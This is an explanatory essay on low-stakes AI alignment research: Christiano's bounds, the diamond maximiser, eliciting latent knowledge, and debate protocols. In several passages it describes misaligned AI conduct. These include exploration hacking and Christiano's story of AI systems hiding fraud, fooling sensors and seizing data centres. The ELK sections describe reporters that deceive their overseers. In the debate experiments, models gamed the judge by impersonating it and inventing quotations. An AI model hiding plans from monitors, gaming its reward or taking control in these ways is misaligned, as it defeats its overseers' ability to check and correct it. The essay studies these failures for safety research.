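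A capable network might also interfere with the search. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well so that training won't reinforce it. Christiano assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random, so it tries some alternatives. But random actions are unlikely to produce a long, elaborate plan that the model is avoiding. Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect exploration hacking, but don't yet know how to rule it out. A model that hacks exploration is protecting a goal of its own, so some of the inner alignment problem may remain even when the stakes are low.

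Another gap is that Zinkevich's basic bound compares the learner with one fixed setting, but the aligned AI in Christiano's argument changes as the actual AI becomes more capable. *Online Convex Programming*, an online explanation of Zinkevich's method, describes a version for moving targets, with a bound that depends on how far the target moves in total. No learner can keep up with a target that moves a substantial distance at every step.

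Christiano isn't worried by this. He says similar methods can compare the actual model with the best transformed version of itself. He would also accept a comparison with one fixed target, the most competent aligned model at the end of training, though he expects such a bound to be somewhat harder to get.

The largest gap is that nobody can compute U. Which of two plans is better may depend on facts that people won't learn for years. Christiano therefore asks only that the AI do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time, rather than in every possible sequence of events. He doesn't think this changes the basic picture.

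Unlike slow learning, errors in the objective can cause a loss that grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. If each score can be wrong by up to δ (delta), training may favour an output that is worse than the alternative by as much as 2δ, so the loss over T decisions can reach 2δT. In the example above, scoring errors of 5% of ρ would permit a loss of 10% of everything at stake, and retraining more often wouldn't reduce it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out during training, so they worry about systematic ones.

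### Disaster in small steps

A low-stakes world can still end badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No AI could take over suddenly, but if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, their situation could gradually get worse.

He published a story along these lines in 2021. AI systems begin to run factories, warehouses and investments. People soon can't follow the details, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether products sell and their account balances rise. Early on, an AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalising any fraud they later discover and by adding cameras, satellites and audits. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually notice.

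This works for a long time, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have. AI systems design the factories, the regulations and the sensors, so people can only find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons by asking another AI. They train some AI systems to look for danger, but these always report something frightening, and nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports never show any sign of trouble.

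Christiano wrote that alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in this story than he expected. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and didn't offer it as his forecast.

One objection is that some AI inspector could earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that if people could understand the evidence, they would already be training systems to explain it to them. The story requires plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He agreed that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

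There are reasons to expect at least some loss of understanding. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and that they are numerous and think quickly. Today, someone who deploys an AI often has to understand the field it will work in, but AI may automate that step too.

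Most of the story before the last part is low-stakes. The last part is not, because the machines seize the data centres before anyone can respond. If a million earlier decisions each lose a millionth of everything, together they lose everything. A perfect objective would give each of those decisions a slightly lower score, and training would correct the pattern. An objective based on what the cameras show would not lower their scores, because no single decision causes visible trouble.

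Small decisions can also raise the stakes of later ones. Suppose a company replaces an inspection system that people understand with one that only machines understand. Uₜ might hardly change, since it is defined assuming that aligned AI will run the new system from then on. After thousands of such replacements, a single bad decision could do far more damage than at the start. The limit ρ has to hold at every step, so developers can't rely on a single check that a setting is low-stakes.

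Buhl and colleagues' own plan has a small version of the problem. Before anyone uses a paper from the data centre, the developers check, for example, whether it contains untrue claims. A paper could pass these checks and still mislead readers through its framing, or through many errors that are each harmless alone. Checking the assistant's individual actions during the research would help somewhat, but Buhl and colleagues think catching errors that are harmful only in combination might require other methods.

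## Which simplifying assumptions are fair, and which hide the difficulty?

Researchers who study the low-stakes setting make alignment easier by assuming that people have time to correct an AI's mistakes. Christiano told Filan that he likes this starting point mainly because the assumption is about the world the AI will operate in. He distrusts assumptions that some part of the AI will work well.

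Suppose a manager is choosing between designs for a new warehouse. Assuming that no more than 500 orders will arrive in a day makes her job easier, but she still needs a design that can handle 500. If she instead assumes that her software will forecast demand perfectly, reserve stock costs money and has no use, so the cheapest design has no reserves. The design that looks best under this assumption is the one that will fail worst if the forecast is wrong.

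Christiano thinks the same thing happens in alignment research. He compares assuming that part of an algorithm works to using a "magical ingredient". The solutions that look best will tend to be those that rely on the ingredient to solve most of the problem. An assumption about the environment limits this, because the designer still has to solve the rest of the problem.

### Assuming that the AI adopts its objective

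Suppose some developers assume that a trained AI will try to score well on whatever objective they train it on. This rules out an AI that secretly pursues another goal, such as making paperclips. The developers want to know which plan for expanding a warehouse will be best for the town in fifty years. They ask the AI to predict what a panel of residents will think of each plan by then, and promise to score its predictions when the time comes. Under their assumption, the AI gives its honest best guess today. The developers then carry out the plan with the best prediction, having only had to write a question and arrange for a panel.

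Nobody has scored a fifty-year prediction, so training has never favoured an honest one over a flattering one. The AI may have learned to predict accurately in all cases, or only when someone will soon check. Both habits would have earned the same scores so far, and the developers assumed it had learned the first.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano says he might have made a mistake if he had worked on a looser definition of outer alignment. If he had assumed that models try to get a low training loss, he might have relied on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, which he considers "basically a dead end". He doesn't explain why in the post.

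Christiano could also have assumed that models generalise correctly whenever the objective is good. An AI trained on questions whose answers people can check, such as whether a parcel arrived, would then also answer honestly when people can't check, such as when asked whether a complicated contract is fair. But he thinks that how models generalise from the first kind of question to the second is a core part of outer alignment, so this assumption would have hidden some of the problem he meant to study.

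### Five starting points

| Assumption | What it removes | What remains | How a researcher could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tries to optimise the true reward | Wrong goals, and wrong generalisation from training | Specifying the reward | Leave the reward vague and rely on the AI to pursue the intended version |
| Training gets close enough to an optimal policy, so it is enough that every optimal policy is good | The difficulty of learning | Finding a reward with no bad optimal policy | Choose a reward that no real system could learn from |
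| Decisions are low-stakes | Sudden, irreversible harm | Scoring decisions accurately, including ones people don't understand | Use a training method that raises the stakes |
| People can recognise catastrophes | Deciding what counts as a catastrophe | Avoiding catastrophes in rare and new situations | Ask people to judge plans they can't follow |
| Computing power is unlimited and the goal is simple | Cost, and the complexity of human values | Saying what the AI should compute | Use exact simulation in place of reasoning |

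The first two assumptions are about the AI or its training, the third is about its environment, and the fourth is about the people overseeing it. The fifth is partly about the available hardware, which makes it an awkward case for Christiano's test.

### Shah's alternatives

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, discussed these choices with Christiano in the comments on the 2021 post. Shah liked the low-stakes assumption, but mostly because it matched his intuitions about how to divide up alignment. He thought other subproblems were similarly clean, such as the one that assumes the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function.

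Christiano replied that it was unclear what this meant. Training gives an AI rewards in particular situations, and more than one rule can fit them, as with the maze in which every door was red, so it is unclear which rule is the true reward in a new situation. The designer could state the reward directly instead of giving examples, but the reward depends on the environment, and nobody can write code that precisely defines something like a satisfied customer. Whether the AI is "actually trying" also depends on its beliefs, which are just as hard to define.

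Shah said he had been imagining a Cartesian boundary, where the AI sits outside the world and affects it only through its outputs. The reward function would assign a value to every possible state of the world, so there would be only one correct answer in any new situation. Christiano asked what form these states would take, and how anyone would specify a function that takes them as input.

Shah also suggested a way to avoid the word "trying". The designer would look for a reward for which every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) is good for people. This is close to Hubinger's 2020 definition of outer alignment. Shah would then assume that a real system does worse than an optimal one, but not catastrophically worse.

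Christiano was "quite scared of assuming optimality", partly because the assumption leaves out how many examples a system needs to learn. His example was debate, a training method in which one AI defends an answer, another attacks it and a judge decides who won. If training always finds the optimal policy, the attacking AI could produce random words and, very occasionally, give a perfect rebuttal by chance.

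Suppose a false answer loses only to one rebuttal of 20 words, and the opponent picks each word at random from a list of 1,000. The opponent will find the rebuttal on average once in 10⁶⁰ debates. A true answer has no such weakness, so an optimal debater would always tell the truth to gain this minuscule advantage. But a real debater would never encounter the rebuttal in training, so it would have no reason to prefer the truth. Christiano wants to exclude methods like this whatever the environment, because they require too much of the learning algorithm.

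Shah pointed out that the low-stakes assumption also removes most of the difficulties of an AI being part of the world it acts on. It rules out an AI that rewrites its own reward or takes over its training, but not one that gradually changes what its designers want. Christiano answered that it does so through a plausible claim about the world, that the reward really is safe from tampering. He was more worried about the other consequences of a Cartesian boundary, because he no longer knew what kinds of object he was reasoning about.

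Shah then revised the opinion he planned to publish. His first draft noted that the low-stakes assumption is about the environment, an input to the problem, and not about the AI, an output, but he had only a vague intuition that this mattered. In the new version, he wrote that an assumption about an input is much nicer because it is harder to exploit unfairly.

Another reason he liked the low-stakes setting is that the objective only has to be good enough in the situations where developers actually train the AI. They don't need to specify a perfect one in advance.

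Shah applied his conclusion only to "not-too-strong" assumptions. This qualification matters because a researcher could assume that every warehouse has an infallible inspector who tells the developers the true value of each plan. The inspector is part of the environment, but assuming she exists already solves outer alignment. Christiano's test therefore identifies one common way for an assumption to be unfair, but it can't show that an assumption is fair.

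### Assuming that people can recognise a catastrophe

Christiano pairs the low-stakes problem with one in which a single decision can be disastrous. Here he assumes that people can detect a catastrophe, or that they can trust their own judgement of how good an action is. The researcher has to build a system that never does anything catastrophic, even in situations that are rare or unlike its training. People here have the good judgement they may lack in the low-stakes problem, but they may not have the time that problem gives them.

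Whether it is fair to assume that people can recognise a catastrophe depends largely on when they can recognise it. Anyone can tell that an ammonia leak was a disaster after it has happened, but the developers still have to find the circumstances in which the AI would cause one. If people could easily recognise every dangerous plan in advance, they could block those plans, which would leave little to solve. A fair version of this problem has to specify who judges the plans, how early and with how much effort. Christiano wrote in 2021 that researchers didn't quite know how to formulate the catastrophe problem, which was one of his reasons for starting with low stakes.

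### Unlimited computing power and a simple goal

In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) of MIRI looks for problems that researchers couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet and some robotic factories. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and it may take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares argues that nobody knows how to write its program.

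Computer scientists do know how to write one for some other tasks. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and gives each answer a score. With enough computing power, a program could get very good scores as follows:

- It treats every possible computer program, up to some limit of complexity, as a guess about how the box works.
- It discards the guesses that don't fit what the box has done so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain.
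- It chooses the answers that these guesses predict will score highest.

The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score. Soares's assumption serves the same purpose as Christiano's assumption that the training process is safe from tampering.

This program only needs its guesses to predict a score, so it never has to examine what they contain. A diamond-making program has no score to predict. It must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them, and it must still be able to find them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares notes that a supervisor could press a reward button whenever the program did something useful, which would give it a score to predict. But he doubts that the right behaviour for a highly intelligent system is always to maximise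 a signal controlled by someone much less intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, uses the same problem in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) to separate the difficulty of describing human values from the other difficulties of alignment. He defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. In a comment, a reader quotes a version that called for three, as in graphite, and asks whether it should be four. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it is easy to define, but a mistake still got into the definition.

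A correct definition of diamond still leaves a lot to solve. The computer is part of the world, so its program has to account for the fact that an anvil falling on the computer would end its work. If it builds other machines to help, they must also have the goal of making diamonds. It may also meet other agents that can predict what it will do. In Yudkowsky's simpler version, the computer sits outside the world and no other agent predicts its choices. He thinks the main remaining difficulty would be recognising diamonds as the program's model of physics changes.

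Christiano said of the diamond problem that he was "skeptical that it's much easier than what we really care about". The problem may even include work that an aligned AI could avoid. A warehouse AI that people regularly retrain doesn't need a goal that survives every discovery in physics, because people can correct its scores as they go. If the problem does include avoidable work, identifying diamonds is only a component of one plan for alignment.

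Christiano's test seems to allow the assumption of unlimited computing power, because the size of a computer is a fact about the world outside the algorithm. But a researcher can still use it to avoid the hard part of a problem. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the method, discusses an AI that must decide whether to build a successor. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and see whether the results were good. But it would have to be larger than any successor it simulated, so it could approve only weaker ones. The simulation also avoids the interesting question of how an AI could trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict. The article's remedy is to add that question to the problem as a new requirement.

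Another way to avoid the difficulty is to represent it with a symbol. For example, a researcher might write a formula for the value of an action and add a term for whatever the action does to the AI's own hardware. If she can't say how to compute that term, she hasn't solved the problem. According to the article, one warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write.

A subtler worry is that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to study the wrong questions. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested that the assumption could make a problem conceptually harder. Soares replied that a program can always leave the extra power unused. Kaj Sotala answered that the assumption might still misdirect researchers' attention. A program with unlimited power can replace all its ideas about diamonds with one exact model of particles, but it then has to identify diamonds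 within that model. A real system would keep several rough models and switch between them, so it might never face the problem in that form.

Soares defended looking for the missing theory by pointing to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on large collections of improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed a general way to represent probabilities and causes, which replaced a whole class of these rules. Cannell responded that this method had replaced the rules in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most others.

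Soares expected that a future programmer who knew how to build a general AI could explain how it models the world, rather than say she didn't know because it was just a big neural network. Developers of today's most capable systems would have to give something closer to the second answer. Researchers evidently did not need Soares's theory to build very capable AI, but this doesn't refute his main concern that building powerful systems without understanding them is dangerous.

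### Can a method exploit the low-stakes assumption?

Christiano considered how someone might misuse his low-stakes assumption. If the stakes depend on how developers train the AI, a researcher could propose a method that makes tampering easy and then use the assumption to rule tampering out. He answered that "if your algorithm introduces high stakes internally then that's your problem," because the assumption describes a real problem in the world and doesn't cover dangers that the method adds.

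Planning van routes is a low-stakes task. To score the routes more accurately, the developers might build a second AI and let it edit every warehouse's delivery records. One bad decision by the second AI could corrupt all of the training data. The low-stakes assumption covers only the route planning, so the developers would have to show separately that the second AI's decisions are low-stakes too.

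Christiano admitted that his answer was not "totally fair", because U, the expected utility of an output, depends on the training procedure. An output's consequences depend partly on what the developers have connected the AI to. He still felt much better about this answer than about the alternatives. Latency also depends on the method. If experts need sixteen days to score a decision instead of one, k could be sixteen times as large, and the delayed-feedback bound ρ√(kT) would be four times as large.

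Another reader of the post wondered whether assuming fixed low stakes would favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. It could if researchers compared methods only by the accuracy of their scores, because they would then prefer the slow experts and the powerful second AI. To avoid this, they would have to re-estimate ρ and k for each method they propose.

Estimating ρ is difficult because the estimate has to cover every possible output, including those nobody has thought of. Soares describes a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human designer would have relied on. If the researchers had tested their circuits on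 a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would have missed this possibility. Developers who list the ways a van route could cause harm may miss some too.

*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's post, contains a case that is hard to classify. Suppose a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. The notes suggest high-stakes failure as one of several possible classifications. Christiano's formal definition supports that reading if the AI meets the preconditions one at a time. Meeting each of the first 99 barely lowers U, because U assumes that an aligned AI then takes over and never completes the set, so nearly all of the loss comes from meeting the last one.

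The notes also suggest treating each precondition as harmful in itself. If each one carried a hundredth of the total penalty, training could discourage the AI long before it reached the last. But developers would need to know the preconditions in advance, and the AI might need some of them, such as access to the loading dock's controls, for its ordinary work. This approach would make the problem low-stakes by requiring the objective to cover more.

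The reader who worried about training methods also argued that the low-stakes setting removes less of the generalisation problem than it first appears to. In that setting, it is acceptable for the AI to mishandle the first days of a port strike, but the objective has to score those days correctly from the start.

This is manageable if people can look at the late parcels and judge each decision themselves. It is harder if the scores come from another neural network trained on past human judgements, because the strike is a distributional shift for that network too.

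## How far has the search for a good objective got?

Even developers who frequently retrain an AI need scores that stay accurate when people can't follow what the AI is doing. Christiano had spent years looking for a way to produce such scores before he defined the low-stakes setting. He has found a way that each of his candidate methods could fail in theory. Researchers have since tried some of these methods on real models, with better results than the worst case would suggest.

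### Propose, refute, revise

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a training algorithm that might work and trying to tell a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can tell one, he repairs the algorithm or looks for another. He also rejects an algorithm if it would make an AI uncompetitive with ordinary ones.

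Even an unlikely story can lead Christiano to give up on an algorithm. When Shah asked him how compelling the story must be, he said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He tests his stories by adding detail, such as which settings the AI changes and how an outsider could then reach the cameras. Sometimes the details contradict each other, and he can drop the story.

He chose this harsh standard because most other approaches depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow. An algorithm with no plausible failure story should work however those facts turn out. He also finds it quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm that meets the standard at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to reveal simple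 situations where misalignment seems inevitable, which would also be worth knowing.

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible. He had called this kind of misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and one commenter objected that anyone should expect it by default from optimising hard for almost anything. Christiano compared it to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer now sends every keystroke to a stranger. He agreed that badly secured software does this by default, but he thought that people who write their code properly should be able to rule it out.

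The word "plausible" is a weak point in the method. A computer scientist can show that an algorithm is slow by writing down the exact input that slows it, but nobody can write down a whole world. Christiano considers this mostly a difference of degree, and points out that modern cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

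### Rating predicted video

Christiano starts with a simple algorithm that uses human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras. Developers train one network to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People then watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the highest rating. In a warehouse, that might be a video of full shelves and vans leaving on time.

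In the failure story, a predictive network models the world better than the raters do. Some plans acquire influence in ways that the network can easily predict but people can't see. For example, the AI might put a security flaw in some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It could then use this influence to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. The search selects for this because a fiction can look better than anything that could really happen.

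Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. One obvious remedy is to install more cameras and have them watch each other. In a later report, he and his colleagues called this good practice, but they didn't want people's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI could find ways around them.

### Amplification and debate

AI assistants could also help people with the ratings. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to an assistant, which can split its question further, until the questions are small enough for a person to check. In debate, one AI defends an answer and another looks for flaws in it. Either way, an assistant might point out that a plan introduces a security flaw the manager had missed.

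Christiano's story of how both methods fail depends on where an AI gets its knowledge. Suppose gradient descent tests a vast number of possible physics models against a great deal of video and settles on a good one. The model can predict events that no camera records, such as what code a computer is running. But the search that found it was far larger than anything the AI can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the network to store. A person therefore can't divide the search among assistants, and a debater can't take a judge through it.

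If the developers refuse to use a model they can't check, their AI will be less useful than one that uses it. If they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras, and their assistants have no way to extract the off-screen facts that would reveal the hack.

Shah noted that people had raised a related case early on, doubting that amplification could translate between two languages if the humans involved knew only one. Knowledge of a language comes from a very large number of examples, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it by splitting a sentence into smaller questions.

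### Imitative generalization

Ordinary training accepts any network that predicts the data. Imitative generalization, the next method in the chain, searches only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. It looks for a model that seems plausible to her and lets her predict the data herself, such as the next pixel of a video. She could then use the same model to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

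But the best model may not represent anything she cares about. Christiano imagines one that describes the world as atoms. The video is stored in a computer, so the model can predict every frame directly from the computer's atoms. Labelling which atoms make up a van would make the model more complicated without improving any prediction, so a search that favours simple models leaves the labels out.

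Christiano found that this story contradicted itself, because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains that computer. The problem remained, though, because a real AI would have to use shortcuts, and these could still be quite unlike human concepts. The note about vans would then be missing for the same reason. He concluded that the revised story could probably happen and went back to looking for something better than imitative generalization.

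### The diamond in the vault

In each of these stories, the AI has information people need, but training gives it no reason to tell them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a problem in its own right, usually called ELK.

In their example, an AI operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. As in the first algorithm, it predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the owner rates the videos. Two plans end with the same picture of the diamond on its pedestal, one because the diamond is safe and the other because a robber has tampered with the camera. The network must in some sense know about the tampering to predict the picture in the second case. The owner would like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

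The simplest approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers train it on easy cases, in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer hard questions truthfully. But at least two kinds of reporter would get every easy question right:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
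- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

When a robber fools the camera so well that no person could tell, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The training data contains only cases in which people know the truth, so it can't separate the two. If people ever make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator scores better, because it repeats the mistake.

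### Better data, or a better choice of reporter

Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data on which the human simulator would fail. They played a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a case that defeats it.

In one strategy, a trusted person plans the tampering and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws, and she exploits number 9. A person watching the video considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the watcher will be marked wrong. However, a reporter could instead imitate an extremely thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would get every training case right but still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to people.

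Developers could then use AI assistants to teach the planner new physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than anything resembling science would need. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train. Developers with limited compute would be left with attacks that the AI understood and the planner did not. Imitative generalization might give the planner the missing knowledge, but the planner could then end up with a model of the world that lacks the concept of "diamond".

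Other strategies leave the data alone and penalise some property of the human simulator's calculations.

| What developers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the breaker defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts is more complicated still |
| Computing time | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be cheap on the cases in the training data |
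| Reliance on results that the predictor computes late | The predictor may work out that the diamond is gone before it works out the final picture | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense with any other |
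| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator admits tampering only when people could notice it | A bad reporter may learn to make its false answers look consistent |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (December 2021) didn't rule out all of these approaches. It suggested that some clever dataset might make honest answers require the least computation, particularly in combination with consistency checks, and left this for further research. It expressed hope that another year's work would bring an answer much closer, or at least show why the problem was so difficult.

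The Alignment Research Center ran a prize for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that considers pairs of worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter can distinguish the two worlds without telling the truth about either, so developers would also need some other way to make its answers match what happened to the diamond.

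### A proof that good feedback isn't enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restated the problem mathematically. They draw the AI's situation as a network of causes. For example, sunshine affects the temperature and rainfall in a weather report, the AI reads the report, and the developers score its answers. If the developers have no measurement of sunshine, their scores can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

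Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. They call an AI robustly capable if it makes the best possible decisions, according to its training objective, in every situation in a given range. They prove that in suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that is in a position to work out the answer is truthful exactly when it is honest. This seems to imply that developers need only reward correct answers.

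Two further theorems show why this can fail. They concern an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, which is a more general version of the human simulator:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will be this kind of simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between AIs that do equally well in training.

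The proof of the second theorem relies on the honest AI and the simulator getting the same scores in training. It shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the AI and favour an honest one, which is what the penalties in the table were meant to do. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. They assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same set of variables, so they leave out the case in which the AI has no concept of a diamond.

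The first theorem is more worrying for the low-stakes setting. Christiano's argument depends on training the AI on the decisions that actually come up, and people will misjudge some of them. If a warehouse manager always approves contracts with penalties hidden in an appendix, her approvals become part of the training data. The AI can learn to predict when she will approve, and further training will improve its predictions. Leaving such contracts out of the data would avoid this, but then the second theorem applies.

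### Early tests with weak supervisors

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise AI work that they couldn't assess unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole research project in quantitative social science. Assessing the result takes human judgement, but even an expert would find it very hard to assess all of it directly.

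Testing a method of oversight is awkward because researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether the supervisors found them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a workaround that researchers call sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts can't, then see whether non-experts can match the experts with a model's help. Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised the idea in 2022 and tried it on question answering.

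In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with a weak model and trained a stronger model on its labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this work as showing that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. The simplest approach to ELK rests on the same hope, that a model trained on imperfect or easy labels will use what it already knows. The 2023 result is encouraging evidence about how some models generalise, but it can't rule out that a more capable model would learn its supervisor's errors.

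### What debate can guarantee

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and much of the research on scalable oversight has since focused on it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains its appeal with the example of an AI that writes a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, until the two disagree only about how one library behaves in the version the company uses. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

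A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the claim and see that it is false. The dishonest one then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be wrong, but finding out which means finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater can't win, even though both know the argument is flawed. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

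Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover divides its argument into subclaims, and an estimator only assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges the last claim. The prover earns a reward only if it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error.

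A prover can't gain much by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover obscures the next step in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point.

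An honest estimator can provably avoid losing, on average, to any dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. The proof constructs the estimates by online gradient descent, which Zinkevich analysed. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answer to every subclaim it uses and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

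As an example of a stable argument, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the doubt about the conclusion is at most four times the doubt about each study. An argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps is wrong is much less stable. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects its answer even if the answer is correct. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the method less useful.

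The guarantee also weakens in long debates. If each level of an argument can multiply doubt by four and the argument has five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Training would have to detect that small signal among much larger random rewards. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small. A corrected version of the paper came out in July 2026 because the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in its definition of stability.

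### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate still works when training optimises strongly against the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The judge never saw the correct answers and stayed fixed throughout training.

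Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. These comments appeared in about 90% of the model's solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received whatever share of the reward the solver didn't. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy near its peak. Without correct answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding the decline matters more than the size of the peak:

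| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate training did not make the critic honest. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating the solver, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The solver still became more accurate, apparently because solving the problem remained the easiest way to win.

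This result depended on a limit on the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

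Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's group attributes the difference from its own results to the easier problems in the Wells experiment, on which the starting model already did nearly as well as it could. Because the two groups report opposite trends in reward hacking, it is too early to say that debate training generally reduces it.

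### When does a critic help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues tested the judge without doing any training. They gave models 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, and asked a weaker model to decide whether each answer was right. In some trials the judge saw only output from the model that produced the answer, and in others it also saw output from a critic.

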